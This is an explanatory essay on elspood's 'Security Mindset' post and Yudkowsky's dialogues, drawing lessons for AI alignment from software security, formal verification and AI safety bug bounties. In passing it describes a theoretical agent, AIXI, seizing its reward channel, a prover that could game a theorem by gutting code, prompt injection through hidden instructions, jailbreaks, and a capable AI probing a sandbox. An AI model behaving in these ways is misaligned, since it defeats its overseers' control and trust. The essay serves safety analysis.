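# elspood's "Security Mindset" post: what twenty years of software security failures suggest about AI alignment

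## What is the security mindset, and what had Yudkowsky argued from it?

On 21 June 2022 a computer security professional who writes as elspood published *Security Mindset*, an essay on what two decades of software security failures might teach people who work on AI alignment. It appeared on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running interest in the risks of advanced AI. elspood had worked in security since September 2000, on both sides of the trade: "red teams" attack an organization's systems to find the weak points, and "blue teams" defend them. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and elspood has systems far beyond people in mind. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. The post draws five lessons:

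1. A system will show any kind of failure that its designers did not deliberately design against, so alignment will not come about by accident.
2. A list of known attacks cannot stop the next attack, but people should compile the list anyway, because the work may lead them to the real fix.
3. Organizations get the security that their incentives reward, and the same will hold for alignment.
4. Real assurance requires formal proof, and since proof is out of reach in general, developers owe the strongest assurance they can get.
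5. Companies usually survive a security breach, whereas humanity should not expect to survive an unaligned AGI.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier had written about the security mindset in 2008. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest writers on alignment, had applied the idea to AGI in two dialogues of November 2017, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* and *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*.

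elspood's post neither names Yudkowsky nor argues with him. LessWrong prints beneath its copy of the first dialogue a list of later posts that link to it, and does the same for the second. elspood's post is on neither list, so it most likely links to neither dialogue. Yudkowsky's influence is visible all the same. The sentence "There will be no fire alarm" echoes the title of another of his 2017 essays, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, in which he argued that no sign of approaching AGI will ever be clear enough for everyone to agree that the time to act has come. If the post links to him anywhere, it is probably there. And in replies to readers elspood does mention him, as someone who built a reputation by breaking other people's alignment proposals.

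### Schneier's ant farm

The standard illustration of the security mindset comes from Schneier's *The Security Mindset* (2008), in which he recalled opening a children's ant farm with a friend. Instead of ants, the box held a card on which the buyer wrote an address for the company to mail them to. His friend marvelled that ants could be sent by mail, while Schneier noticed that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone whose address he wrote on the card.

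Schneier wrote that engineers think about how to make things work, while the security mindset means thinking about how things "can be made to fail". He suspected that this mindset is far harder to teach than cryptography or even safecracking. His essay was prompted by a University of Washington course in which Tadayoshi Kohno was trying to teach it anyway, partly by having students review the security of ordinary things. One student had collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, and then asked who else could have driven it away.

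Several readers objected that any good engineer thinks about failure. One of them, Pat Cahalan, gave an answer that seems right. A structural engineer asks what happens when the sideways load on a building passes some limit, or when a flood softens the soil. But a burglar, unlike a flood, looks for the weakest point. Yudkowsky's first dialogue quantifies how much difference this makes.

### Why a search is worse than bad luck

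The dialogue is between Amber, a philanthropist who wants a more reliable Internet, and Coral, a security professional who mostly speaks for Yudkowsky. Coral asks Amber to picture a program that takes in one kilobyte of input per session. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program do something its designer never intended. The chance that a random input is one of these is one in 10²³⁰⁰. At a billion random inputs a second, the average wait for a bad one would be about 10²²⁹¹ seconds, and the universe is only some 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, so years of ordinary use would turn up nothing wrong. But someone who understands the program may still find a bad input quickly by searching where the code is likely to break.

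Amber concludes that security is hard because the programmer faces an opponent who may be smarter. Coral calls this almost right, but says the part that matters is optimization, meaning any process that systematically selects for particular outcomes and so drives a system into states it would never reach by accident. A program with no bad inputs is safe from an opponent of any intelligence, but a program that has some is in danger from any process that selects for them, whether or not anybody wishes its owner harm.

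For AI, this means that the argument does not depend on the machine being malicious. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an encyclopedia page that Yudkowsky and others last updated in August 2017, gives an example. Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, a purely theoretical agent that picks whatever actions bring it the highest reward signal. He imagined that its makers would train it by controlling that signal. Nick Hay, a student of his, pointed out that AIXI could collect more reward by taking the reward channel away from its makers. AIXI would do this because it brings more reward, not because it was malfunctioning or bore anyone ill will.

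### Three ways to protect a password

Yudkowsky splits what Schneier described into two skills. He calls the easier one ordinary paranoia, which means imagining attacks one at a time, including clever ones, and blocking each. The harder one is defending against mistakes in one's own assumptions. In his terms, only people with both skills have the full security mindset. His worked example is a computer that checks passwords.

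An ordinary paranoid imagines a thief reading the password file and moves the file to a specially protected part of the disk. The system's safety now depends on the assumption that nobody can read that file. Coral dislikes needing that assumption. The special code protecting the file runs less often than ordinary code, so it is more likely to have unnoticed bugs, and there may be a way to read the disk that bypasses it.

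Amber's next idea is to encrypt the file. But the computer must decrypt the file to check a password, so it has to keep the key somewhere, and the thief may steal the key too. Hiding seven keys in seven places would hardly help, because the thefts are not independent events. A thief who has the encrypted file and the first key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and can then get the other keys with little extra effort. Each hiding place also needs its own code, which may contain the bug that lets the thief in.

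In the third design, the computer stores no passwords. It puts each one through a one-way hash, a function that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse, and keeps only the result. When somebody logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored one. A thief who reads the whole file still has no password to type at the login prompt, so the design doesn't depend on the assumption that the file is unreadable.

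Coral would keep the file hidden anyway, in case the hash turns out to be weak, and would add random characters to each password before hashing it, to protect users who chose weak passwords. These are fallbacks, and the main defence should hold without them. Piling up defences that nobody fully trusts can backfire. The Arbital page gives the example of the German Enigma cipher machine, whose designers added a reflector that sent every letter back through the wheels. This scrambled the text further, but it also guaranteed that no letter was ever encrypted as itself, which helped the codebreakers greatly.

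A former security consultant, commenting on *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, pointed out that even with hashing, the user usually sends the password itself to the server, which holds it in memory for a moment. The commenter sketched schemes in which the user proves they know the password without ever sending it. Like hashing, these schemes remove one more assumption that the system's security depends on.

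A second example starts without an attacker. Companies used to send automatic emails from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own, assuming that replies went nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and began receiving the replies, including bounced messages that contained bank statements and details of military bases in Iraq. An ordinary paranoid would have asked how likely it was that anyone would register the name. Coral would use an address the company controls so that she didn't have to estimate that.

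As practice for the harder skill, Coral suggests writing down, in statements of plain fact, why one believes a system is safe. "Nobody can guess the password" is not enough, because it only restates the hope. Coral prefers two claims, that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (it is as unpredictable as 50 coin tosses) and that no attacker gets more than a trillion guesses. The second claim rests on three others: the system refuses attempts less than a second apart, the attacker keeps going for less than a month, and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. An engineer can check every number in this argument. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so the attacker gets at most about 780 billion guesses. There are 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 quadrillion, equally likely passwords, so the chance of guessing any one password is below one in a thousand.

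It is doubtful that the two skills differ in kind. Yudkowsky suspects that many able programmers will never acquire the second. A LessWrong reader who had taken a computer security class replied that its exam scores formed a single hump, where an all-or-nothing talent should produce two, and that most organizations lack even ordinary paranoia. One set of exam scores is weak evidence, since the exam may not have tested this rare talent, but Yudkowsky's evidence for an innate gap is mostly his impression of people. The distinction between the designs is better supported, and it does not depend on who can think of them. In *Security Mindset* (2022), the forum's guide page on the subject, abramdemski describes it without reference to talent: a good security argument has few assumptions, each very certain, and its conclusion is a guarantee worth having.

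### Asking for a yes

Yudkowsky interrupts the first dialogue to apply these ideas to AGI. He had once proposed measuring how fast an AI system improves, so that it could not make large gains overnight with nobody watching. The person he was talking to thought such rapid improvement unlikely, but Yudkowsky replied that nobody should have to guess. In his view, a system's makers have written the wrong code if a certain speed of improvement would lead it to hurt people, however unlikely that speed is. He would have the system suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until a programmer had checked its progress.

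The same reasoning favors whitelists over blacklists. Under a blacklist, the operator forbids capabilities known to be dangerous and the system may use all others, including any it newly discovers. Safety then depends on the operator being present, attentive and fast enough to forbid dangerous new capabilities before the system uses them. Under a whitelist, the system may use only methods the operator has approved, so safety doesn't depend on how fast it discovers new ones. Yudkowsky adds that an AGI should never run a search that would hurt people if it found something, even when its makers are confident that the search will find nothing.

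This is advice on how to choose a design, and Yudkowsky did not have the design itself. A whitelist works only if the system reliably recognizes a new capability as new and then waits, and getting it to do that is already a good part of the alignment problem. He also tried to write a plain-fact statement for a neural network, roughly that training will reach only settings of the network with certain properties, and that no setting with those properties would work out how to kill the programmer. He conceded at once that this was still too loose, and he had found nothing for AGI that corresponds to the one-way hash.

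### Why the skill has to sit at the top

The second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, came out a day later and turns from designs to the organizations that produce them. Amber has invested in a company that raised $100 million to build drones that will fly around poor countries buying and selling goods. Its head, Mr. Topaz, plans to think about security after the prototype works. When Amber worries that someone could trick the drones into handing over money, he answers that of course nobody will program them to give money to just anyone.

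Coral's case against leaving security until later follows from the kilobyte example. An attacker can search everything that faces the outside world, then everything those parts interact with, and so on, and one weak component may be enough. Adding a password prompt at the end does not change any of those components. Developers who want a secure system have to build all of it with security in mind and keep it smaller. Coral says OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, cannot do a tenth of what the popular system Ubuntu does, because its developers could not review that much code with the same care. For a new kind of product, Coral expects caution to add at least two years or 50% to development time, whichever is less. A better method would not remove this disadvantage, because a careless rival could use the same method and skip the checks.

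Amber proposes appointing a special adviser. Coral expects the adviser to lose, because security measures take time and mean giving up features, and an outsider with little standing would have to argue for each one against colleagues who have a deadline. For something as hard as a secure operating system, Coral wants three experienced professionals working full time with high authority, one of them a cofounder. Hiring them is also hard, because people without the skill have trouble telling who has it. As evidence, Coral points to the many websites that require capitals, digits and punctuation, and so accept "Password1!" but reject a long string of random words that would be much harder to guess.

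Coral doubts that her help could raise the project's chances from 0% to 10%, because success often follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. On such a curve, good work multiplies the odds instead of adding percentage points. If the odds against Mr. Topaz start at 1,000,000 to 1 and tactful advice multiplies his odds of success by five, the odds against him fall to 200,000 to 1, and the probability of a secure drone rises from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. The same fivefold help would move a project with a 15% chance from odds of 15:85 to 75:85, a chance of about 47%.

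Yudkowsky invented these figures to show the shape of the curve, and the dialogue has no data on where real projects fall on it. A reader with experience of large companies described two cases in the comments. A medical equipment company put one of its own developers in charge of security and sent him to training courses and hacker conferences. After some years he could judge consultants' work and hire real professionals, which Coral had thought close to hopeless for a firm that starts without the skill. A second company did the same, and its security people also became good at the job, but they quit in frustration at how little say they had.

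## Can failures be prevented by design, by lists of known attacks, or by proof?

elspood used to tell software developers that "security doesn't happen by accident." In *Security Mindset* this becomes a claim about AGI: if its makers have not deliberately designed it to avoid some failure mode, it will have that failure mode. elspood grants that they may get lucky and never trigger it. Having a failure mode and triggering it are different things, as Yudkowsky's kilobyte example showed. A record of good behavior shows that nobody has triggered a failure yet. It is weak evidence that the failure mode is absent, and weaker still once something starts searching for it.

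Developers often plan a feature as a "user story", a sentence or two about what some user wants to do. For each user story, elspood asked teams to write at least three "abuser stories" describing ways to misuse the feature. In the post's examples, a customer of an online shop might order 2⁶⁴ + 1 items. A computer that stores the quantity in 64 bits starts again from zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so it may record an order for one item. Another customer might pay −$100 and collect a refund. A third might type JavaScript, the programming language that browsers run, into the order details, hoping it will run in the browser of whoever opens the order.

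The negative payment is the hardest of these for a machine to catch, because it doesn't cause a crash. *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, uses the term logic bugs for cases where software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Someone has to think of the rule that payments must be positive before anyone can check it. Writing abuser stories is a low-effort way to get people to think of such rules.

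elspood found it hard to teach the security mindset to most engineers, but one or two security "champions" in a team greatly improved its chances. This is more hopeful than Coral was in Yudkowsky's second dialogue, though she was talking about a secure operating system and elspood mostly about business software. For alignment, elspood wants champions in as many machine learning teams as possible, and wants them to think up entirely new classes of failure.

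The lesson is too strong if taken literally. Somebody has to design a failure out, but it need not be the person who builds the system. A buffer overflow, for example, happens when a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. A developer who writes a web application in a language that manages memory automatically will not produce one, even if they have never heard of buffer overflows, because the language's designers removed that failure mode.

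elspood also thinks it is probably impossible to list even every category of failure. If AGI will have every failure mode its makers did not design against, and their list is bound to be incomplete, then planning for failures one at a time cannot be enough. elspood advises planning for as many as anyone can think of, which lowers the risk by an unknown amount. To do better, the makers would need a design that also covers failures nobody has listed. The post's next lesson is about how people find such a design.

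### The same flaw every year

elspood tested one client's systems annually and every year reported the same cross-site scripting (XSS) flaw. A web page reaches the browser as a single stream of text, with commands to the browser mixed in among words for the reader. Suppose a site copies a user's text into a page unchanged, and that text contains a command to run a script. The browser will run the script with the rights of whoever is viewing the page, so the script may be able to read that person's messages or place orders in their name.

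The client's developers responded with filters that looked for the attack text in elspood's last report. Each year the filters grew more complicated, and elspood still got past them. Browsers offer many ways to start a script and accept many spellings of each, so the number of possible attack texts has no practical limit. A filter covers only the ones its developers thought of.

The real fix is output encoding. Before the site puts a user's text into a page, it replaces every character that the browser might read as part of a command with a code that the browser displays as that character. An angle bracket, for example, appears on the screen instead of opening a command. The site does not need to recognize an attack, because it treats all text from users the same way. Like the hashed passwords in Yudkowsky's dialogue, output encoding removes an assumption that safety depended on, here that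 the developers know what an attack looks like.

The characters the site must replace depend on where the text will appear. In the body of a page, the main danger is the angle bracket. Inside a quoted setting, such as the address of a link, a quotation mark can end the setting early, and the browser may then treat what follows as a new command. Text inside a script must follow JavaScript's rules instead. An encoding that is correct for one place can therefore leave the site open to attack in another.

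In the post, elspood compares the client's filters to airport security, where travelers take off their shoes and surrender liquids because of past plots. When a reader asked what a more fundamental approach would look like, elspood mentioned, among other things, reinforced cockpit doors, which keep a hijacker out whether he has a gun or a knife.

### What the list is for

Yudkowsky would agree with all of this, but elspood differs from him on the second half of the lesson's title, "Blacklists Are Useless, But Make Them Anyway". In elspood's account, the industry had to see many XSS attacks and failed fixes before it stopped trying to clean up input and began encoding output. Because nobody can tell in advance which example will lead to the insight, elspood thinks people should keep documenting ways that AGI might fail, even long after this seems to have stopped being useful. Yudkowsky wants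 people to examine their assumptions directly, whereas elspood thinks they often discover which assumption is wrong by compiling a long list of failures.

One reader objected that although the average developer was slow to learn the correct fix for XSS, a few people knew it from the beginning, whereas nobody knows the fix for alignment. elspood agreed that some people had worked out the XSS fix sooner, but argued that if even the small security community had trouble spreading the knowledge, the average machine learning engineer will probably do unsafe things for a very long time. elspood added that even the people who understood output encoding early took a while to define the contexts precisely enough to be confident of covering every edge case.

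The point about engineers is about how slowly a known fix spreads, so it does not show that lists produce fixes. The point about edge cases is more relevant, because a long list collects edge cases, but there the experts were refining an idea they already had. XSS is therefore a very good example of slow spread but only a middling example of discovery by listing. It came first in the nonprofit MITRE's yearly ranking of software weaknesses, *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), as it had the year before. The ranking drew on 39,080 recorded vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025). A mailing-list post signed Joe counts XSS among five weaknesses that have been in the Top 25 since 2009. XSS probably ranks first because it is so common, since MITRE's page counts only seven XSS flaws in the US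 government's catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, against 20 for the ninth-place weakness, which lets an attacker run operating system commands.

Another reader suggested that blacklists work better when they name outcomes rather than methods. Listing ways to kill a person is of little use, but a rule against causing death covers them all. A list of outcomes would also be short and would not go out of date. But somebody, or the AI itself, would then face the difficulty of predicting which actions will lead to a death.

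elspood sees a bigger obstacle to using the method on AGI. Security engineers had thousands of real attacks to learn from, while alignment researchers have to imagine most of theirs, and the first real failure may kill everyone. Real cases of AI misbehavior have accumulated since 2022, though in much weaker systems than the ones elspood has in mind.

### What the halting problem rules out

Making a list of failures longer never proves that it is complete. Testing has the same weakness. elspood reports that development teams sometimes reach 95% code coverage with heroic effort, meaning that their tests run 95% of the program's code. But code that works on one input may fail on another, and even a million tests try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

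The third technical lesson is titled "Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible" because only a formal proof covers every possible attack. The impossibility comes from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The same limit applies to security. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever reveal a certain password. For any program P, an engineer could write a second program that runs P in isolation, so that P can't reveal the password itself, and then reveals the password if P stops. Checking the second program would therefore show whether P stops, which Turing proved no program can do for every P.

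A reader with an interest in formal methods objected that this rules out much less than the title suggests. A checker can return "secure" for some programs, "insecure, for this reason" for others, and "uncertain, please improve it" for the rest. Turing's result means only that no checker can eliminate the third result completely. That is acceptable to developers because they only need to write a program that the checker can approve, not check every conceivable program.

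elspood proposed a narrower claim, and the reader accepted it. No checker can reliably analyze everything put before it, but people can probably, with great difficulty, design systems that a machine can check for the qualities of alignment they want, "if such qualities can also be formally defined." elspood also conceded that many, perhaps all, of the security properties people want from software could have formal proofs, and could already see a path to many of them. That is a long way from "provably impossible".

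The reader did not think proof was easy either. After researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that let programs infer each other's secrets, the reader spent a fair amount of time trying to work out how to prove that a program leaks nothing in such indirect ways, and made little progress. The reader also thought Löb's theorem was a more relevant limit for AI than the halting problem. Roughly, the theorem implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true. This makes it hard for an AI to show that a successor reasoning with the same system will be trustworthy.

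elspood and the reader still disagreed about priorities. The reader thought humanity would need software proven correct to survive, because an ordinary programming mistake in a supposedly aligned AI could kill everyone. elspood could imagine people solving alignment before software security, and thought people working on other kinds of software reliability might need to switch to alignment.

### Bugs that developers can no longer write

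Engineers can make whole classes of bug impossible without a full proof. elspood spent many years looking for ways to do this and found scalable solutions for only about 80% of web application vulnerabilities. A solution is "scalable" in elspood's sense if developers can no longer introduce the bug. For example, buffer overflows vanished from web applications because developers lost direct access to memory. The 80% is one expert's estimate, though elspood published the underlying work as a table of vulnerabilities and solutions.

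A reader gave the programming language Rust as another example. Its compiler tracks which part of a program is responsible for each piece of memory and rejects code that might use memory wrongly. Some developers find these restrictions unacceptable, but many others work well within them. The reader thought this self-selection had given Rust's community a culture of building security in from the start.

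Outside web applications, memory bugs are still a leading problem. Six of the 25 entries on MITRE's 2025 list are buffer overflows, reads or writes outside the proper bounds, or uses of memory the program has already released. These six account for 39 of the 123 exploited vulnerabilities the list counts. Languages that prevent most of these bugs have existed for decades, but much software is written in older languages that do not.

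The same reader also recommended capability-based design, which gives each program only the access it needs. A program that counts words, for example, can only receive text and output the count, so an attacker who takes it over can't open a network connection. Engineers then have to defend one small access system instead of every program on the computer. The reader was unsure what the equivalent for AI would be, but suggested some kind of sandbox, a sealed environment to run it in. elspood had doubted in the post that restrictions on what developers can do would suit most AI research. A sandbox would also make safety depend heavily on one component, which a capable AI might search for flaws.

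### What Anthropic and Theorem proved

elspood wrote in 2022 that the industry had not yet managed to produce secure software, and that alignment was probably several orders of magnitude harder. Four years later, proofs about software have become much cheaper. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, give the usual comparison, the core of an operating system called seL4, which took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify. The new project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

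The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program enormous numbers of partly random inputs to see whether it crashes. Each library had at least one fuzz harness, a small test program that passes such inputs to it. The researchers compiled each harness with its library, adding checks that turn hidden memory errors into visible crashes. Software then generated a theorem stating that, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the compiled program ends normally, with no memory error and no failed internal check. Claude wrote the proof, and the proof checker Rocq verified it. The researchers did this for 239 harnesses.

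The theorem covers every input smaller than 64 megabytes, and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. This is the kind of guarantee needed in Yudkowsky's kilobyte example. Claude also found and patched hundreds of bugs, including some that only inputs of tens of megabytes would trigger. It could in principle have satisfied the theorem by rewriting a library to do almost nothing, so the researchers penalized patches and audited all of them.

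It matters little that an AI wrote the proofs. As Kleppmann (2025) had pointed out in *Prediction*, a language model can write nonsense without doing harm, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again. But people still have to trust the checker, the mathematical description of the processor and of Linux, and above all the theorem itself. The description covers a program running a single thread on a RISC-V processor, a less common design than the x86 chips in most PCs. (Eight days later, Leip (2026) reported a similar proof for an x86 program in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*.) Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the property that was proved. By that standard, seL4 and the new project are hard to compare, because the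 seL4 team proved that their code does what a detailed specification requires, which is far more than proving that it doesn't crash.

### Somebody still has to say what to prove

Lim and colleagues constructed an example of a correct proof about a faulty library. The library lets a program open a stream of data, read from it and close it. On each read, the library should compare the number of bytes requested with the number remaining, but it mistakenly compares it with the length of the whole stream. A program that reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream and then asks for 40 more gets 16 bytes from beyond the end. The library's fuzz harness reads only once before closing the stream, so a prover can show that the harness never crashes even though the bug remains.

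In 29 of the libraries from Anthropic's project, the existing harnesses called on average 22.1% of the functions each library offers to other programs. Lim and colleagues had AI agents write broader harnesses that allow any legal sequence of calls, and these reached 89.3%. Nobody has yet proved the resulting theorems, which are harder to prove because the sequences can be of any length. Lim and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is now deciding what to prove rather than how to prove it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a verification company, say much the same in *The proof is in the spec*.

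Their agents could work out what to prove because each library's code and documentation already explained how to use it. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude likewise proved that the Linux kernel's compression code conforms to a published standard. Without such a document, somebody has to translate ordinary language into mathematics. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying AI agents' plans, found that automatic translations are usually well formed but often get the meaning wrong. In one of the studies, blocking most of an agent's unsafe actions one at a time did not reliably result in the agent completing its task safely.

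No comparable document exists for alignment. Unlike the claim that a program does not crash, the claim that a system pursues what its makers and users intend is about more than the states of a machine. It is also about what people want and what the system's actions will do to the world, and nobody knows how to write that as a theorem. A company could prove that the software running an AI model has no memory errors without learning anything about what the model will decide to do. Even for the online shop, a proof that the software never crashes would not rule out the negative refund.

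People therefore still cannot formally define the qualities they want, which was the condition in the 2022 exchange. elspood did not rule out a set of formal tests for alignment, but expected that researchers would have to invent and try hundreds of formalisms before finding one. elspood also thought it might be impossible to align an arbitrarily capable optimizer, at least with a degree of assurance that a human could understand.

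## What does the post say about incentives, bounties and the cost of failure?

elspood's third lesson, "You Get What You Pay For", suggests why web developers kept producing cross-site scripting flaws long after experts had worked out the fix. In elspood's experience, the most reliable predictor of an organization's rate of security defects was how strongly its leaders supported security work, mostly meaning the incentives they set. *Security Mindset* applies this to AGI, arguing that whether the winning team's mission explicitly calls for strong alignment will probably affect the outcome more than anything else.

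Praise for security from the chief executive at monthly meetings helps, but elspood wants jobs and pay to depend on security too. One employer threatened to fire any developer who closed a security defect without fixing it. Bonuses for leaders whose teams had few defects and fixed them quickly also helped. elspood would reward staff for pointing out incentives that work against safety.

This is one professional's experience, and elspood doesn't say how many organizations it covers. Leaders may also find security easier to support where the engineers are already good at it. The bonuses have a weakness too, because a manager can lower the number of recorded defects by looking for fewer of them, and the threat of dismissal applies only to defects already recorded. An AI company that paid its leaders when its models passed alignment tests would have the same problem.

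The LessWrong reader who had taken a computer security class described two employers that fit elspood's account. The first had a large breach of user data and hired expensive consultants to review its code, but it formed no security team and skipped a basic step that would have stopped the same flaw from recurring. The second did have a security team, but was still hit by a cross-site scripting attack because one engineer had used the ordinary print function instead of the safe one. Nobody had searched the code for other uses of the ordinary function. The reader's explanation was that nobody gets promoted for preventing an attack, and probably nobody gets fired for making one possible.

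Bad incentives can also produce too much security of the wrong kind. elspood thinks airport screening looks the way it does because the organization that runs it mainly wants to avoid blame. If airlines were responsible instead, elspood expects most would screen only enough to reassure their customers. An AI company that mainly wants to avoid blame might likewise prefer precautions that outsiders can see.

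### Champions and founders

elspood's security champions are members of ordinary development teams, whereas Yudkowsky wants someone with the skill among a company's founders. The two proposals are closer than they look. A champion can spot a flaw but usually can't delay a release, which is why elspood also wants leaders to have a stake in security. Both writers expect skilled people without backing to lose arguments against a deadline.

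They differ more on where skilled people come from, since elspood developed champions while Yudkowsky thinks the skill may be largely innate. The reader with the two employers thought Yudkowsky's view could discourage people who want to learn. This reader also thought programmers write the foolish password rules Yudkowsky cites because they want to finish the feature, and checking for a digit is much easier than measuring how unpredictable a password is. As an exercise, the reader suggested writing a program slowly, looking for every bug by reading the code, and only then running it and counting the missed bugs, a method that had improved the reader's own skill dramatically.

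Finding bugs in one's own code is closer to ordinary paranoia than to the rarer skill Yudkowsky has in mind, so this doesn't refute him. But elspood's champions did not need that skill to make a large difference.

### A billion dollars for exposing a dangerous project

Software companies often pay bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who find and report a flaw. elspood proposes using similar payments to expose dangerous AI projects. Insiders could be rewarded for revealing reckless work, and organizations could be paid to share their alignment plans. The rewards would start small, for easy finds, and grow as more donors, and perhaps governments, joined in. elspood doubts that anyone would turn in a rogue AI operation for $10,000, but can imagine a billion-dollar bounty for information that could save the world. elspood argues that if nobody claimed it, that would be some evidence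 that rogue research had stopped.

How strongly an unclaimed bounty suggests that no project exists depends on how likely somebody would be to claim it if one did. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance of a secret dangerous project and, if it exists, a 60% chance that somebody would have exposed it by now. The chance that the project exists and nobody has talked is 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%, and the chance that there is no project is 80%. If nobody has talked, the probability of a project is therefore 8/88, or about 9%. If the chance of exposure were only 10%, the probability would be 18/98, or about 18%, and the sponsors would have learned almost nothing from the silence.

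A bounty should work better against large projects. If each insider independently has a 1% chance of coming forward, the chance that at least one does is about 63% for a project with 100 insiders and under 10% for one with ten. Real insiders do not decide independently, since they share an employer and often own its stock. They also have to know that the project is dangerous. A team that wrongly believes its system is safe has nothing to report, and elspood expects AGI to fail in ways its makers did not foresee.

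One commenter on the post had offered $1,000 to anyone who could persuade them to change their mind about an alignment idea, but no one had taken up the offer. Another commenter replied that they had never heard of the offer, which appeared only on the first commenter's profile page. The lack of takers was therefore not evidence that the ideas were sound.

A different reader objected that a big bounty could encourage someone to build a dangerous AI in a country where that is still legal, have a friend report it, and split the reward. This is a serious problem for a billion-dollar bounty, which could pay for a lot of AI development. The sponsors could refuse to pay anyone who had worked on the system, but those people have the best evidence. They could keep the reward below the cost of building the system, but then it might not tempt well-paid insiders.

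### What AI companies pay for now

The large AI companies now pay outsiders to find safety flaws in their products. OpenAI (2026) launched a public program in March for abuse and safety problems that do not count as ordinary security vulnerabilities. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a June 2026 essay that cites elspood's post, compares OpenAI's program with those at Anthropic and Google and concludes that all three are too narrow.

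OpenAI mostly rewards cases in which an AI agent causes material harm, for example because an attacker has hidden instructions in something the agent reads. By June it had paid for six vulnerabilities, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The essay's author thinks this is most likely because OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but adds that too few people may know about the program or that OpenAI may be rejecting too many submissions. As with an unclaimed bounty, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because OpenAI doesn't publish what it accepts and rejects.

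OpenAI asks in its announcement that a flaw be reproducible at least half the time, although the program's rules allow exceptions for some severe cases. The essay calls this far too strict, and arithmetic supports that judgment. An attack that works one time in ten misses the threshold, but someone who tries it 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent.

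Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that works across a set of dangerous biology questions. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to give harmful answers it would normally refuse. Participants need relevant experience and must sign a nondisclosure agreement. Google pays up to $20,000, mainly for reports of AI systems taking harmful actions or leaking private data, and does not reward jailbreaks.

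All of these programs cover flaws in the companies' own systems. None pays employees to reveal that a company is running a dangerous project. That was elspood's more original idea, though the essay mentions it only as worth considering. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, fills part of this gap by protecting certain employees of AI developers from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger, but it offers them no reward.

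elspood also wrote that bug bounties "scale gracefully", and recent experience is less encouraging. According to Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, the security company's account of its own program, valid reports have always been a fairly small share of the total, and AI has made this dramatically worse. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, grew so frustrated with worthless AI-written reports that he ended its cash rewards in January 2026. A billion-dollar bounty would attract far more false claims, and the judges could often check them only by getting inside a private laboratory. A modest trial is more realistic. In a 2023 report, Rethink Priorities estimated that a well-resourced trial of AI safety bounties would cost up to $500,000 and take four months of staff time. It suggested that AI companies either hold open contests decided by a panel of judges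 or invite trusted people to test their internal systems.

### Who will break the proposals?

Bounties can also reward people for finding holes in plans for aligning AI. The reader who had offered $1,000 suggested a tournament. In each round, a "builder" proposes a plan for safe AI, a "breaker" tries to show it would fail, and a judge moderates. Builders are scored against other builders, and breakers against other breakers. Two builders can each face the same two breakers, so that neither is penalized for meeting the stronger one. The best advance to the next round. The reader hoped that repeated tournaments would reveal which objections most plans fail to answer.

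The reader's theory was that status explains the shortage of criticism. Whoever solves alignment will be famous, so builders have a motive to overlook weak points in their own plans. Breakers risk annoying people and get little credit for finding flaws, because everyone assumes most proposals are easy to break. Critics therefore tend to say "that won't work" without describing the failure in detail.

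elspood replied with counterexamples: Yudkowsky himself, and the many high-status breakers in computer security, where bounty leaderboards and hacker conferences reward them. This shows that a field can reward breakers, but it doesn't show that alignment did so in 2022. The security leaderboards exist partly because companies pay for flaws and because a breaker can usually demonstrate one on a running system. A breaker of an alignment plan often has only an argument. elspood suggested a public leaderboard with bounties on alignment proposals, perhaps through an existing bounty company, and thought that a proposal which survived ever larger rewards might be workable.

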